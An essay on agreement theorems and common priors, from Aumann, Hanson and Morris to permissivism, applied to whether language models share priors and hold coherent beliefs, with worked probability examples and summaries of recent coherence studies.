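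*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes pre-rationality as treating the details of one's creation like an update, and calls the argument "not clearly right". In an exchange in *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality*, a reader suspected that, if born in the Dark Ages, they would have had far less rational beliefs, and that this other self would simply have been mistaken, not correctly updating a sensible pre-prior on different data. Hanson agreed that his definition excludes anyone who thinks a crazy programmer would have given them crazy beliefs. He said his main purpose was to show that people who are not crazy, and who commonly believe this of each other, do not agree to disagree. The exclusion is a serious restriction for AI agents, because a model may have good reason to think that another developer's training would have given it bad probabilities.

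### A corpus as evidence

To apply the information view to language models, one can treat a corpus as a set of observations. Suppose two models must state the probability that a medical treatment will work on the next patient, and the only relevant text in each corpus is a set of reports on earlier patients. The treatment has some fixed but unknown success rate. A convenient family of priors for such a rate is Beta(a, b). After s successes in n cases, an agent with this prior gives the next case a probability of success of

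(a + s) / (a + b + n).

Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior from Aumann's coin example.

Suppose both models start from the uniform prior, and one is trained on a corpus that records 60 successes in 100 cases and the other on a corpus that records 30 in 100. They assign success probabilities of 61/102 = 0.598 and 31/102 = 0.304. The difference comes entirely from their training data. A model trained on both corpora would have 90 successes in 200 cases and assign 91/202 = 0.450. If each model has the other's prior and number of cases, they can both reach 0.450 by exchanging only their probabilities, because 0.598 could only have come from 60 successes.

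Overlapping corpora make this harder. Suppose 50 of the cases, with 25 successes, appear in both corpora. Together the corpora then contain only 150 different cases with 65 successes, so the right answer is 66/152 = 0.434. Calculating it requires identifying the shared cases, which can't be done from the models' stated probabilities.

Both models could instead be trained on the corpus with 60 successes in 100 cases, with the second starting from Beta(20, 80), which puts the expected success rate at 0.2. The first model's estimate would still be 0.598, while the second's would be 80/200 = 0.400. Both were trained on the same reports, so this gap seems to come from their priors.

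A defender of the information view can answer that the second model might have started from the same prior as the first and read 98 more reports, since an agent with a uniform prior would arrive at exactly Beta(20, 80) after seeing 19 successes in 98 cases. This is a small example of Aaronson's regress. The regress is appealing because one can always describe this prior as the result of earlier evidence. Its weakness is that the evidence may never have existed, as would be the case if a developer simply set the second model's starting point at Beta(20, 80).

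### When more data brings agreement

If the shared corpus grows to 6,000 successes in 10,000 cases, the first model's probability is 0.600 and the second's is 0.596. This near agreement suggests another defence of the common prior assumption, which is that agents may start with different priors but end up with nearly the same probabilities once they share enough experience.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* describes two agents with different priors who watch the same endless stream of data and condition on it correctly. If they agree about which events have probability zero, each is certain that their forecasts of the whole future stream will converge. The distance between two forecasts is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event.

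The proof uses the ratio of the probabilities that the two agents gave in advance to the data seen so far. The ratio changes whenever one agent gives an observation a higher probability than the other does. If the agents agree about what is possible, the ratio settles at a positive limit. The distance between their forecasts equals how far, on average, one of them expects the ratio will move from its current value, divided by twice that value, so the distance shrinks to zero as the ratio settles.

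Convergence can be slow. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic with prior Beta(1, 8) and an optimist with prior Beta(8, 1), who watch tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. They initially give heads probabilities of 0.11 and 0.89. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by only about 0.01. But the distance between their forecasts of the whole future is still 0.23, down from 0.99, because they still disagree about the exact long-run frequency of heads.

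Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums up the condition as requiring agents to be "not too opinionated". Suppose one agent is certain that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and another is certain that it does so 40% of the time. Both think any finite series of tosses could happen, but each gives probability zero to the long-run frequency the other expects. Their forecasts will stay at 0.6 and 0.4 however many tosses they see. Language models ordinarily give every possible next token some positive probability, so two models may well both give every finite text positive probability. The coin example shows that this is not enough to guarantee that their forecasts will merge.

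The agents must also see the same data. If the two separate corpora grow to 10,000 cases each and keep their success rates of 60% and 30%, the models will state 0.600 and 0.300, each with less uncertainty than before. Pooling would still give 0.450, but would probably be a mistake, because even two samples of 100 cases from the same source would differ by 30 percentage points less than once in 10,000 times. The reports more likely describe different patients, or reached the two corpora through different kinds of selection. The models then need to determine what their reports are evidence of, which the simple calculation assumed.

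### Doubts about what the evidence means

Agents who see the same data can still disagree if they have small doubts about how to read it. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) study two people who see the same endless series of signals and want to know which of two states is true. In the usual model, they know how often the signals point to the true state, but here they are not quite sure.

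Suppose two people are considering whether a treatment works. The first starts with a probability of 1/3 that it does, and the second with 2/3. The first is almost certain that reports are right between 69.75% and 70.25% of the time, and the second that they are right between 70.75% and 71.25% of the time. Each also assigns a tiny probability to the reports carrying no information about the treatment.

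Suppose 70% of the reports are favourable. The first person becomes nearly certain that the treatment works. The second expected 71% if it worked and 29% if it didn't. After enough reports, neither figure fits, so the second person concludes that the reports are uninformative and returns to 2/3. If 71% are favourable, the second person becomes nearly certain and the first returns to 1/3. If 60% are favourable, both conclude that the reports are uninformative and return to their starting probabilities. Whatever the long-run frequency, their final probabilities differ by at least 1/3. Before seeing any reports, each is nearly certain that they will learn the truth and the other will not.

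This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins, because the two people come to agree about how often future reports will be favourable, even though they still disagree about whether the treatment works. Acemoglu and colleagues give a more familiar case of the same kind of doubt. Nuclear residue at three sites in a country looks like proof of a secret weapons programme, but residue everywhere would suggest that the instruments are responding to something else.

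Pretraining rewards language models for predicting text, so two models could converge on how often a claim will appear in future documents without converging on whether it is true. A thousand pages that repeat a claim might be independent confirmations or copies of one post, and the count alone doesn't show which.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every version of the usual model, some arbitrarily small doubt produces lasting disagreement, though not every small doubt does. In the class of cases they characterise most fully, agreement fails when the probability of surprising frequencies falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, and holds when it falls off fast, as in a normal one. They also find that beliefs that eventually diverge can first stay very close for long periods. Since every corpus is finite, two models might never reach the point where their beliefs diverge, so the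 result is a weaker objection to approximate agreement in practice than to the idea that learning guarantees it.

### The random seed

Two training runs can use the same code and corpus and still produce different models if their *random seeds* differ. A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, which here include the network's initial weights and the order of the training documents. Suppose that, given the same context, the model trained with seed 1 gives an election result a probability of 0.62 and the model trained with seed 2 gives it 0.55. The corpus cannot explain this difference, because it was the same for both models.

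Hanson's argument applies more clearly to seeds than to genes. Evolution may have adapted genes to the world, but a seed is usually an arbitrary number such as 42. Whoever started the runs could have swapped the seeds, and the swap would have been unrelated to the election. By Hanson's argument, a pre-rational model with this information cannot have a prior that depends on its seed, so the first model would have no reason to favor its own 0.62 over the other's 0.55.

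The argument does not determine what the models should say instead. Pre-rationality only requires them to give the same answer whatever their seed. The average over many training runs would nearly meet that requirement, but so would a fixed answer of 0.5 for this election. Averaging seems more sensible because it keeps what the runs learned from the corpus, but that reason doesn't come from pre-rationality. A single model also usually can't work out the average, because nobody has carried out most of the other runs.

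A model might have better grounds for preferring its own prior when the difference comes from a deliberate choice by its developer. If one developer chose a training procedure after careful tests of accuracy and another chose one carelessly, the first developer's model has some reason to trust its training more. But if the second model has the same information, it should reach the same conclusion and defer to the first. They could keep different priors only if they disagreed about which procedure was better.

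A natural reply is that training isn't conditioning. *Gradient descent*, the optimisation procedure that developers normally use, changes the weights in small steps, one batch of examples at a time. A toy version has a single weight, the estimated chance of success, and moves it a tenth of the way towards each outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If the estimate starts at 0.5, two successes and then a failure move it to 0.55, 0.595 and finally 0.536. If the failure comes first, the estimate ends at 0.555. An agent that conditions a uniform prior on the same three outcomes ends at 0.6 in either order.

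One could explain the effect of order by supposing that the learner expects the success rate to drift, so that recent cases count for more. Repetition is harder to explain, because an agent that conditions on its evidence learns nothing from seeing the same evidence again. Yet a second pass through the same three cases, in the first order, moves the estimate from 0.536 to 0.561. Developers can train a network on the same documents several times, and the result also depends on the step size and on when they stop training.

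Two training runs with different seeds draw their initial weights from the same distribution. A Bayesian learner would use that distribution as its prior over possible networks and condition all of it on the corpus, but a training run draws one network and adjusts it. The probabilities of the two finished models therefore need not follow from conditioning any common earlier distribution. Aaronson's regress fails for language models because tracing the two runs back leads to a random draw of weights, not to a shared prior.

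The reply is weaker against Hanson. His condition requires only that an agent's prior be *as if* it came from conditioning a pre-prior, so if training works differently, that shows at most that the resulting models are not pre-rational. The reply also doesn't rule out a common prior in the formal sense, since one distribution might still happen to generate both models' posteriors, but it removes the reason to expect one. When the corpus leaves a question open, models trained from two different seeds can answer it differently even though neither run processed a document wrongly. Anyone who calls that irrational must hold that rationality constrains an agent's starting point as well as how it updates.

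## The view that rational agents may start from different priors

Bayesians agree that a rational agent updates by conditioning, but disagree about whether rationality also determines the agent's prior. The theory of choice that most economists use, which Leonard Savage published in 1954, does not require any particular prior. Anyone who satisfies Savage's axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a utility function and probabilities that both come from that person's own preferences. Because the axioms concern only one person's preferences among courses of action, two people can satisfy them all and still give the same event different probabilities on the same information.

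### Tastes and probabilities

Savage derives utilities and probabilities together, separately for each decision maker. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists treat the two differently. They let utilities differ from person to person without calling anyone irrational, but in models with private information they nearly always give everyone the same prior.

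Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, reports that Morris found most defences of assuming common priors to be pragmatic. Some economists fear that different priors would let a theory explain anything. Others prefer to model apparent differences in priors as mistakes in processing information, or as differences in utility. Hédoin rejects both defences because economists already let preferences vary, which is no less ad hoc than letting priors vary.

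Suppose a homeowner buys flood insurance and a neighbour with the same house and the same information does not. An economist who insists on a common prior can say that both put the chance of a flood at 2% but the buyer minds the loss three times as much as the neighbour does. An economist who allows different priors can say that they mind the loss equally but the buyer puts the chance at 6%. The decision depends on probability multiplied by lost utility, and 0.02 × 3 equals 0.06 × 1, so both economists predict the same purchase, and the first can explain it without allowing different priors.

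Hanson rejects the parallel between tastes and probabilities. Saying that a flood is unlikely is different from saying that you wouldn't much mind one, so even if rational people may differ in their tastes, it doesn't follow that they may differ in their probabilities. That seems right, and it explains why evidence can count against a probability but not against a taste. Yet two people can mean the same thing by "unlikely" and still start from different probabilities. Hanson's case for a shared prior rests on the separate argument about pre-priors.

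Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) write in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* that the most common defence of the common prior assumption appeals to shared experience. Even where learning brings agents' beliefs together, it doesn't show what they should have believed at the start.

In a passage that Lederman quotes, Morris also argued directly against the assumption, on the grounds that people with common priors could never publicly disagree, yet apparently rational people do so all the time. Financial markets seem to be a good example. If traders share a prior and one wants to sell, the other has evidence that the price is too high, so trade based only on private information should stop. In *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, Hellman (2007) lists other possible reasons why people still trade, including attitudes to risk, limited rationality and a lack of common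 knowledge. Lederman's Evens and Odds are another problem for Morris's argument, since they share a prior and still publicly disagree.

### The worry that anything goes

The economist Larry Samuelson wrote in 2004 that different priors can generate "virtually any outcome" (quoted in Hellman). The online appendix to Mailath and Samuelson's *Learning under Diverse World Views* (2020) gives a precise version of this worry. Its agents know exactly which states make an event true, and they all receive the same news. If nothing restricts their priors, almost any finite pattern of beliefs is possible. The main condition is that an agent can receive encouraging news only if discouraging news was also possible.

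Suppose Ann and Bob both give a merger a probability of 0.5, and tomorrow they will see a letter with either a red or a blue stamp. Ann will move to 0.9 if the stamp is red and 0.2 if it is blue, while Bob will move to 0.2 if it is red and 0.9 if it is blue. Ann's reaction is correct conditioning if her prior gives red a probability of 3/7, because 3/7 × 0.9 + 4/7 × 0.2 = 0.5. Bob's is correct if his prior gives red 4/7. The same construction works for each later letter. If the letters eventually reveal everything, each agent is certain of ending up at the truth, but no finite number of letters rules these priors out.

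A common prior would rule out Ann and Bob's opposite reactions to the same stamp. It rules out much less when an observer doesn't know what each agent has seen, as Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed with their dialogues. An observer who can read the full contexts of two AI agents therefore loses more by dropping the assumption than one who has only the transcript.

Morris showed that specific differences in priors can yield definite predictions. In his *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning* (1995), traders learn about an asset's dividends, and the price includes a premium because each trader may be able to resell the asset before everyone has finished learning.

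In a simple example, an asset pays 1 if the second toss of a coin lands heads. One group of traders starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior and another from Beta(½, ½), both reasonable ways to represent ignorance about the coin. Before any toss, everyone values the asset at 1/2. If the first toss lands heads, the first group values it at 2/3 and the second at 3/4. If it lands tails, they value it at 1/3 and 1/4. If traders cannot sell short and each group has plenty of money, the more optimistic group sets the price, at 3/4 after heads and 1/3 after tails. Everyone thinks heads and tails are equally likely, so the price before the first toss is ½ × 3/4 + ½ × 1/3 = 13/24, or about 0.54. Traders pay more than any of them thinks the asset would be worth if they had to keep it, because they expect to be able to resell it. Morris used this mechanism to explain a puzzle about the pricing of newly listed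 shares.

Hellman, like Morris, denies that anything can happen when priors differ, and he derives a limit on disagreement. For two agents, he chooses a prior for each so that both priors give the same total probability to every cell of either agent's partition. Suppose Ann's prior gives an event probability 0.50 and Bob's gives it 0.45. Then Ann's posterior exceeds Bob's by exactly 0.05 on average, weighted by her prior, so it cannot be common knowledge that her posterior exceeds his by more than 0.05. As the gap between the priors shrinks to zero, the result becomes Aumann's theorem. The objection that "anything goes" is fair only against a theory that puts no limit on this gap.

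### Gul's dilemma and Aumann's reply

Morris questioned the reasons for the common prior assumption, and Gul went on to question whether it means anything. Aumann had concluded from his 1987 theorem that equilibrium is an "unavoidable consequence" of a Bayesian view of the world. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), Gul replied that Aumann's model can be read in two ways and that neither supports this conclusion.

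In the first reading, the model only describes what the players believe now, including their beliefs about one another's beliefs. There was no earlier stage, and the priors are "artifacts of a notational device". The ticket example gives this some support, since Bob's posteriors could not show whether he had thought the draw was fair or had suspected ticket 4. Even so, the existence of a common prior restricts the posteriors, which are real. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) responds to this problem by restating versions of the assumption without an earlier stage.

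In the second reading, the players actually held the prior at some earlier time. But Savage's theory doesn't require their priors to be the same or to be common knowledge. The players' own actions are also a problem. Savage's agents assign probabilities to states and choose among acts, while Aumann's states include what every player does, so a player at the earlier stage would have to assign probabilities to her own future choices as if they were someone else's. In the abstract of *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul calls this reading "distinctively non-Bayesian".

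Aumann replied in 1998 with a model in which information can be added or taken away. He assumed that players with the same information have the same probabilities, and that players who learn something update by Bayes' rule. Together, these assumptions imply a common prior. If Ann and Bob lose everything they heard about the ticket, they have the same probabilities by the first assumption. If Ann then learns whether the number is low or high, and Bob learns whether it is 4, the second assumption means that each updates from those shared probabilities, which are their common prior. Aumann added that the stage without information need not have happened, since axiomatic arguments often depend on hypothetical situations.

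Hédoin calls this defence "merely formal and even tautological", because the first condition already amounts to the common prior assumption. The criticism is fair insofar as the defence is meant to justify that assumption. If Bob suspects a rigged draw, he disagrees with Ann before either has heard anything. He rejects the first condition, and the theorem gives him no reason to accept it. But Aumann did answer the charge that the prior is meaningless, since one can sensibly ask what Ann would believe if she knew less.

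Experimenters can often test whether language models meet Aumann's first condition, a common prior, by removing the documents from their contexts and rerunning the models. Copies of one model then meet the condition automatically, apart from random sampling. Two different models may still disagree, but this violates it only if their training corpora and post-training don't count as information. Nobody can remove either without training a new model.

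Hédoin also doubts that rationality could fix probabilities for social events. Suppose rules such as treating similar possibilities as equally likely determine which prior a rational person should use. What Ann should expect Bob to do depends on Bob's beliefs, so she should use the rules to predict him only if she thinks he follows them too. This is a good objection to applying simple rules mechanically, but it doesn't show that Ann's evidence about Bob permits more than one answer. A defender of common priors can say that the evidence also fixes how likely Bob is to follow the rules.

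Hédoin prefers to explain shared expectations by shared culture, or by *symmetric reasoning*, in which people draw the same conclusions from the same cues and expect others to do so. For example, drivers who see a green light expect the cross traffic to stop because they assume that other drivers interpret a red light as they do. Hédoin shows that people who reason this way can behave exactly as a model with a common prior describes, without any prior beliefs about one another's actions. Copies of a language model might also draw the same conclusions from the same cues, but for their reasoning to be symmetric, each copy would have to expect the others to do so.

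### Uniqueness and permissivism

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about evidence. The *Uniqueness Thesis* is that a given body of evidence permits only one fully rational attitude to any claim. In the Bayesian version that Lederman states, there is a single prior, and a rational agent's confidence in a claim must equal the claim's probability under that prior, given the agent's evidence. *Permissivism* is the view that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one rational attitude.

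The philosopher Roger White defended Uniqueness by imagining a pill that gives someone an opinion at random. If the evidence permits either of two opinions, taking the pill seems as good a way to reach one as thinking about the evidence. The random seed of a training run is much like this pill.

A permissivist can reply that the options don't look equally good to someone who already has a view. Suppose an astronomer gives an infinite universe a probability of 0.7, and the penalty for an inaccurate probability is the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if the universe is infinite and 0 if it isn't. The astronomer expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 from keeping 0.7 and 0.30 from switching to 0.4. A colleague at 0.4 would also expect a larger penalty from switching to 0.7. So neither would take a pill that might change their mind. The reply explains why each keeps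 their view, but it doesn't show that either had a good reason to start there.

The main argument for permissivism that Lederman discusses resembles Morris's argument from public disagreement. Scientists who have debated for decades and jurors at the end of a long trial know one another's opinions but may still disagree. It seems harsh to call them irrational when they have assessed the evidence about as carefully as people can. Lederman accepts that their disagreement can be rational but denies that it refutes Uniqueness, because a shared prior alone does not rule out such disagreement.

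Lederman notes that many people who reject Uniqueness in general still think that some groups share priors on some subjects. Scientists with similar educations might finish their training with the same prior about questions in their field but different priors about politics. This suggests asking whether two language models share a prior on a given subject before asking whether they share one on everything.

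### Disagreement about which variables matter

Mailath and Samuelson propose an explanation for lasting disagreement that doesn't rely on arbitrary priors. Their agents use different *models* in the economist's sense, meaning different sets of variables that they consider relevant. For example, when predicting a share price, one analyst looks at a firm's debts and profits, and another at recent price movements. Both may know that their model is incomplete. Savage thought it hopeless to reason about a full description of the universe and recommended working with small, simplified worlds.

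Each agent's beliefs must fit the facts about the variables in their model, as if they had consulted an unlimited record of past cases. Suppose two fair coins determine whether a project succeeds, and it succeeds only if both land heads. Ann thinks only the first coin matters, and Bob thinks only the second does. Both correctly give success an initial probability of 1/4. Each then sees the coin they think matters. In the record, the project succeeded half the time when Ann's coin landed heads and never when it landed tails, and the same is true of Bob's coin.

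If the first coin lands heads and the second tails, Ann says 1/2 and Bob says 0. Each can work out from the other's number how the other coin landed, but considers that coin irrelevant, so neither changes their estimate. If both coins land heads, they both say 1/2, and averaging their numbers still gives 1/2, even though their combined information makes success certain. Mailath and Samuelson prove more generally that agents whose models differ in more than trivial ways will often fail to agree, and that the right answer can lie outside the range of their beliefs. When the models have enough in common, talking brings the agents' beliefs close together, and the average of those beliefs can be close to the right answer.

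This restricts beliefs much more than allowing arbitrary priors would. If the agents share all their information and every agent considers all of it relevant, they must agree, whatever else their models contain. Ann and Bob could not react in opposite ways to a stamp they both considered relevant. A drawback is that the agents never consider changing their models, even when Bob's success in predicting failures should make Ann wonder about the second coin. So the theory is a better account of how sensible but limited agents disagree than of what ideal rationality permits.

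An operator could create such a disagreement between two copies of a language model by telling one to use only company accounts and the other to use only market prices. The copies would have identical weights, but they might still disagree after exchanging probabilities.

### Two developers with the same evidence

Two developers can read the same research, start from the same base model, and deliberately choose different post-training. Suppose both train a model to state the probability that a program has a security flaw, using a set of similar programs, 10% of which have one. The first developer penalises the squared error of the stated number, so the best answer is 0.10. The second does the same but triples the penalty when a flaw is present, because missed flaws do a lot of damage. The best answer is then 3 × 0.1 / (3 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 0.25.

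The two models learned from the same programs, and their numbers differ by a factor of 2.5. A permissivist shouldn't count these as two reasonable opinions, because the second number combines a probability with a preference for caution. Anyone who knows the penalty can convert it back to 0.10. Hanson's distinction between probabilities and utilities matters here because training can combine both in one number.

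A developer can measure the effect of post-training by testing a model before and after it, since both versions share a pretraining corpus. OpenAI did this for its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), using multiple-choice questions from the exam benchmark MMLU and the probabilities that the model gave to the answer letters. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. The 2026 experiments on 12 models that learned to sample from mathematical distributions found an improvement instead, so post-training can make a model's probabilities better or worse. Neither result is evidence for permissivism, because when one version of a model is better calibrated than another on the same questions, there is an independent reason to prefer its probabilities.

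Permissivism is more plausible where no such test is available. Suppose a corpus records that 8 of 10 earlier vaccines made with one technique won approval, but only 2 of 10 against one disease did. A new vaccine uses that technique against that disease. One developer's post-training leads its model to generalise by technique, and another's leads its model to generalise by disease. With a uniform prior, the first model gives approval a probability of 9/12 = 0.75, and the second gives it 3/12 = 0.25. A defender of Uniqueness would say there is one correct way to weigh the two records, even if neither developer knows it. A permissivist would say both models may be reasonable until someone finds evidence about which record is the better guide.

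If the developers picked their training methods for convenience, Hanson's argument about random seeds applies. But if each developer judged a different kind of record to be more informative, the models have inherited a real difference of judgement, like that between jurors who disagree after hearing the same testimony.

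## The view that language models have no beliefs to disagree about

Both sides in the dispute over Uniqueness assume that the parties to a disagreement have beliefs. In an undated draft, *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, Konigsberg denies that language models have beliefs. If he is right, it makes no sense to ask whether two models share a prior.

### Konigsberg's argument

Konigsberg thinks language models only superficially resemble the agents in Aumann's theorem. They seem to suit the theorem better than people do because copies of a model have identical weights, different models train on much of the same text, and agents in a debate can read everything the others write. But shared text is only an input to the process that produces a model. The model's weights contain what it brings to a question before seeing any evidence, and they also depend on architecture, random seed and fine-tuning.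 So if anything counts as a model's prior, it is the weights, and any two distinct models have different weights.

His main objection, though, is that models have no beliefs at all, and he gives three reasons. First, beliefs are about the world, whereas a model's probabilities are for strings of tokens. A model may write that the chance of rain is 70% because that is a likely continuation of the prompt, without having assigned rain a probability of 0.7. Second, people revise their beliefs when they get evidence, but a model that changes its answer during a debate has only computed a new output from a longer prompt. Third, a belief belongs to someone who acts on it and has a stake in the outcome.

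He adds that models have no private information. If two copies answer the same prompt differently, the cause is random sampling. If two differently built models do so, they differ in how they turn inputs into outputs, and neither has observed something about the world that the other missed. He defines three terms:

- **Genuine disagreement.** Agents with a common prior P genuinely disagree about an event A at state ω if P(A | Π₁(ω)) ≠ P(A | Π₂(ω)), where Πᵢ(ω) is the cell of agent i's partition that contains ω.
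- **Pseudo-disagreement.** Two models, treated as random functions f₁ and f₂ from inputs to output distributions, pseudo-disagree about an input x if f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x). He also counts cases where the distributions are the same but the samples differ.
- **Intra-model pseudo-disagreement.** Two samples from a single model's f(x) differ.

Genuine disagreement is evidence about the world. For example, when Ann learns that Bob's posterior is 1/3, she learns that he did not hear "4". Konigsberg argues that pseudo-disagreement rules out no state of the world and reveals only something about the models. He concludes that people trust model debates, model judges and majority votes among models because these resemble human practices, though the resemblance is superficial. He still sees some use in divergence, since taking many samples is a way to search for a good answer, and wide divergence suggests that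 a question is hard or ambiguous.

### Divergence as evidence

The definitions are too narrow to support the argument. Two copies of a model given different documents each have information the other lacks, but the definition of pseudo-disagreement excludes them because they are one function applied to two inputs.

Different models can have private information too. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, point out that a model trained on text up to August 2024 cannot know who won that year's US presidential election unless it has access to outside tools. A model trained a year later can know the result without them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, had to allow for this when they tested forecasts of share prices. They chose trading days after the release of their main model, GPT-OSS-120B, but several of the other 14 models had later cut-offs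 and might have been trained on the outcomes. A model trained on an election result has observed something about the world, even though the observation is now stored in its weights.

In reply to a similar objection, Konigsberg says that differences between trained models are informative only about the models. But a fact about a model can also be evidence about the world. He answers the point that models' internal states track truth by saying that a thermometer tracks temperature without believing that it is cold. He is right that a thermometer has no beliefs, but its reading is still evidence about the temperature.

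Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5 and then learns that a model has predicted it. If the model predicts 80% of the events that happen and 20% of those that don't, the forecaster should use Bayes' rule to raise the probability to 0.8. This update doesn't depend on the model having beliefs, so divergence between models can be informative even if they have none. There is more reason to distrust consensus, because models with similar training may agree only because they share a mistake.

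His argument is stronger for repeated samples from one model. If a model answers yes with probability 0.9, two independent samples will differ 18% of the time, but the difference adds no information about the world beyond the 0.9 itself. Averaging many samples removes this difference but leaves any lasting difference between models.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case several times, then sampled several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two copies of a model with the same weights and the same evidence can therefore settle into different views for the rest of a conversation. Aumann's framework rules this out, because agents with the same prior and the same information must have the same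 posterior.

### What the theorems need from a belief

Aumann's proof is arithmetic on posteriors, each of which must come from conditioning a shared distribution on what the agent has learned. The agents don't need a stake in the outcome, and the proof would work equally well for two simple programs that looked up their answers in one table of probabilities. Konigsberg says that systems with explicit world models or calibrated Bayesian estimates may need separate treatment. Agreement results don't always need probabilities. In *Deludedly Agreeing to Agree*, Hellman (2012) studies them in both probabilistic and non-probabilistic models of decision.

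Conditioning is a function from evidence to a number, which also weakens the objection that a model only computes a new output from a longer prompt. Ann's posterior after hearing "low" is 1/2 whether she revised an earlier opinion or worked it out from scratch. The test for a model is therefore whether its answers with and without the evidence are related as conditioning requires.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) presents it as part of the simplest way to make sense of the claim that models have degrees of confidence. On this view, a model's probability for rain is whatever stays stable when the question is reworded, guides the model's decisions and responds to evidence. The objection about tokens then becomes an empirical question about whether the string "70%" is just a likely continuation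 or a good guide to everything else the model does about rain.

### Do stated probabilities guide decisions?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate context, for a decision about the same patient. They tested two requirements. First, the stated probability should capture all the model's information about the diagnosis, so that the model's decision gives no further evidence about whether the diagnosis is correct. Second, as the stated probability rises, decisions should shift towards those that suit a patient who has the condition.

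In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the models' decisions carried some information about the diagnosis that their stated probabilities left out. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5 or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Decisions clearly shifted in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly violated the condition in only one.

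Smolin and Wilder ran a broader test on nine models. For each of 500 cases in three domains (kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments), they collected 16 answers, including probabilities, choices and bets. They then tested whether a single hidden number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest. For the most capable models, this number ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. For the best of them, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

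They also described the same decision in three ways: act if the probability exceeds one third, act if a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or accept a bet that wins two points or loses one. An agent that maximises its expected score makes the same choice in all three. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would bet, but the difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

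A less favourable result comes from tasks in which an agent takes a series of actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) counted 682 occasions on which an agent's preferred action changed, but only 14 of these on which any of its six reports about the current state of its environment switched between right and wrong. This suggests that the evidence from single decisions may not carry over to longer tasks. It doesn't show that beliefs played no role, since an agent can reconsider a plan without changing its mind about the facts, and a probability can change without affecting whether a report is right. The reports also helped to predict when the agent's choices would get worse.

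### Do a model's answers fit together?

The simplest test of coherence is whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning switched off, on 480 such pairs of questions about how to label a text. The sums differed from one by 0.122 on average when the model wrote its probabilities and by 0.293 when the researchers read them from the first token of the answer. Read from the first token, the model's answers were no to both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs. Its written answers were more often yes to both. Much of the incoherence depended on how the researchers obtained the probabilities. The paper also cites a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 passed this test almost perfectly.

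Separate questions go to separate copies of a model, and *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) notes that the probability axioms alone don't require separate copies to agree. But if the copies have the same weights and the same facts, a persistent mismatch means that their answers don't all come from a single probability distribution. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends giving the model the same role in every question of a test, because a forecaster and a financial adviser might reasonably answer differently.

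Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave models a harder problem that required reasoning through a fact they could only infer. In one example, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model must judge from past reports whether one of them, the Gazette, is careful. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure must be the weighted average, 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each of these probabilities separately and compared the model's direct answer for the overall probability with the average implied by its other answers.

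GPT-6.1 Sol missed by 1.5 percentage points on average and Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.9. The other five models did worse. To find out why, Potash put some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average error, and rewording changed their errors by similar amounts. But GLM's errors mostly scattered around zero, so averaging over several answers would reduce them, whereas Gemini's scattered around nonzero values, so averaging would still leave an error, typically equivalent to about 7 percentage points near the middle of the scale. Konigsberg's account of divergence as sampling noise therefore fits GLM better than Gemini. Even so, a model can have a stable tendency on each question and still lack one distribution that explains all its answers.

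Andrews and Sarkar measured the distance from such a distribution directly. If a model's probabilities are inconsistent, someone who could bet against it at those odds could guarantee a profit with a set of bets called a *Dutch book*. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to a share's return falling in two neighbouring ranges, and 0.8167 to its falling in either, although the first two add up to 0.7833. Raising each of the first two by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them consistent, and 0.0111 is the guaranteed profit per dollar staked. In general, this profit equals the largest error in any answer when one distribution is fitted to all the answers so as to make that largest error as small as possible.

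Over 14 questions about the next day's return, this error averaged 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Random sampling explained little of GPT-OSS-120B's error, because 95% of its answers were identical across five repetitions. Irrelevant remarks had a far larger effect, and some raised the error about tenfold. Even a note that the user had drunk coffee that morning made the answers significantly less coherent. Asking all 14 questions in one prompt almost eliminated the error, so the model could produce a coherent distribution when it saw the related questions together.

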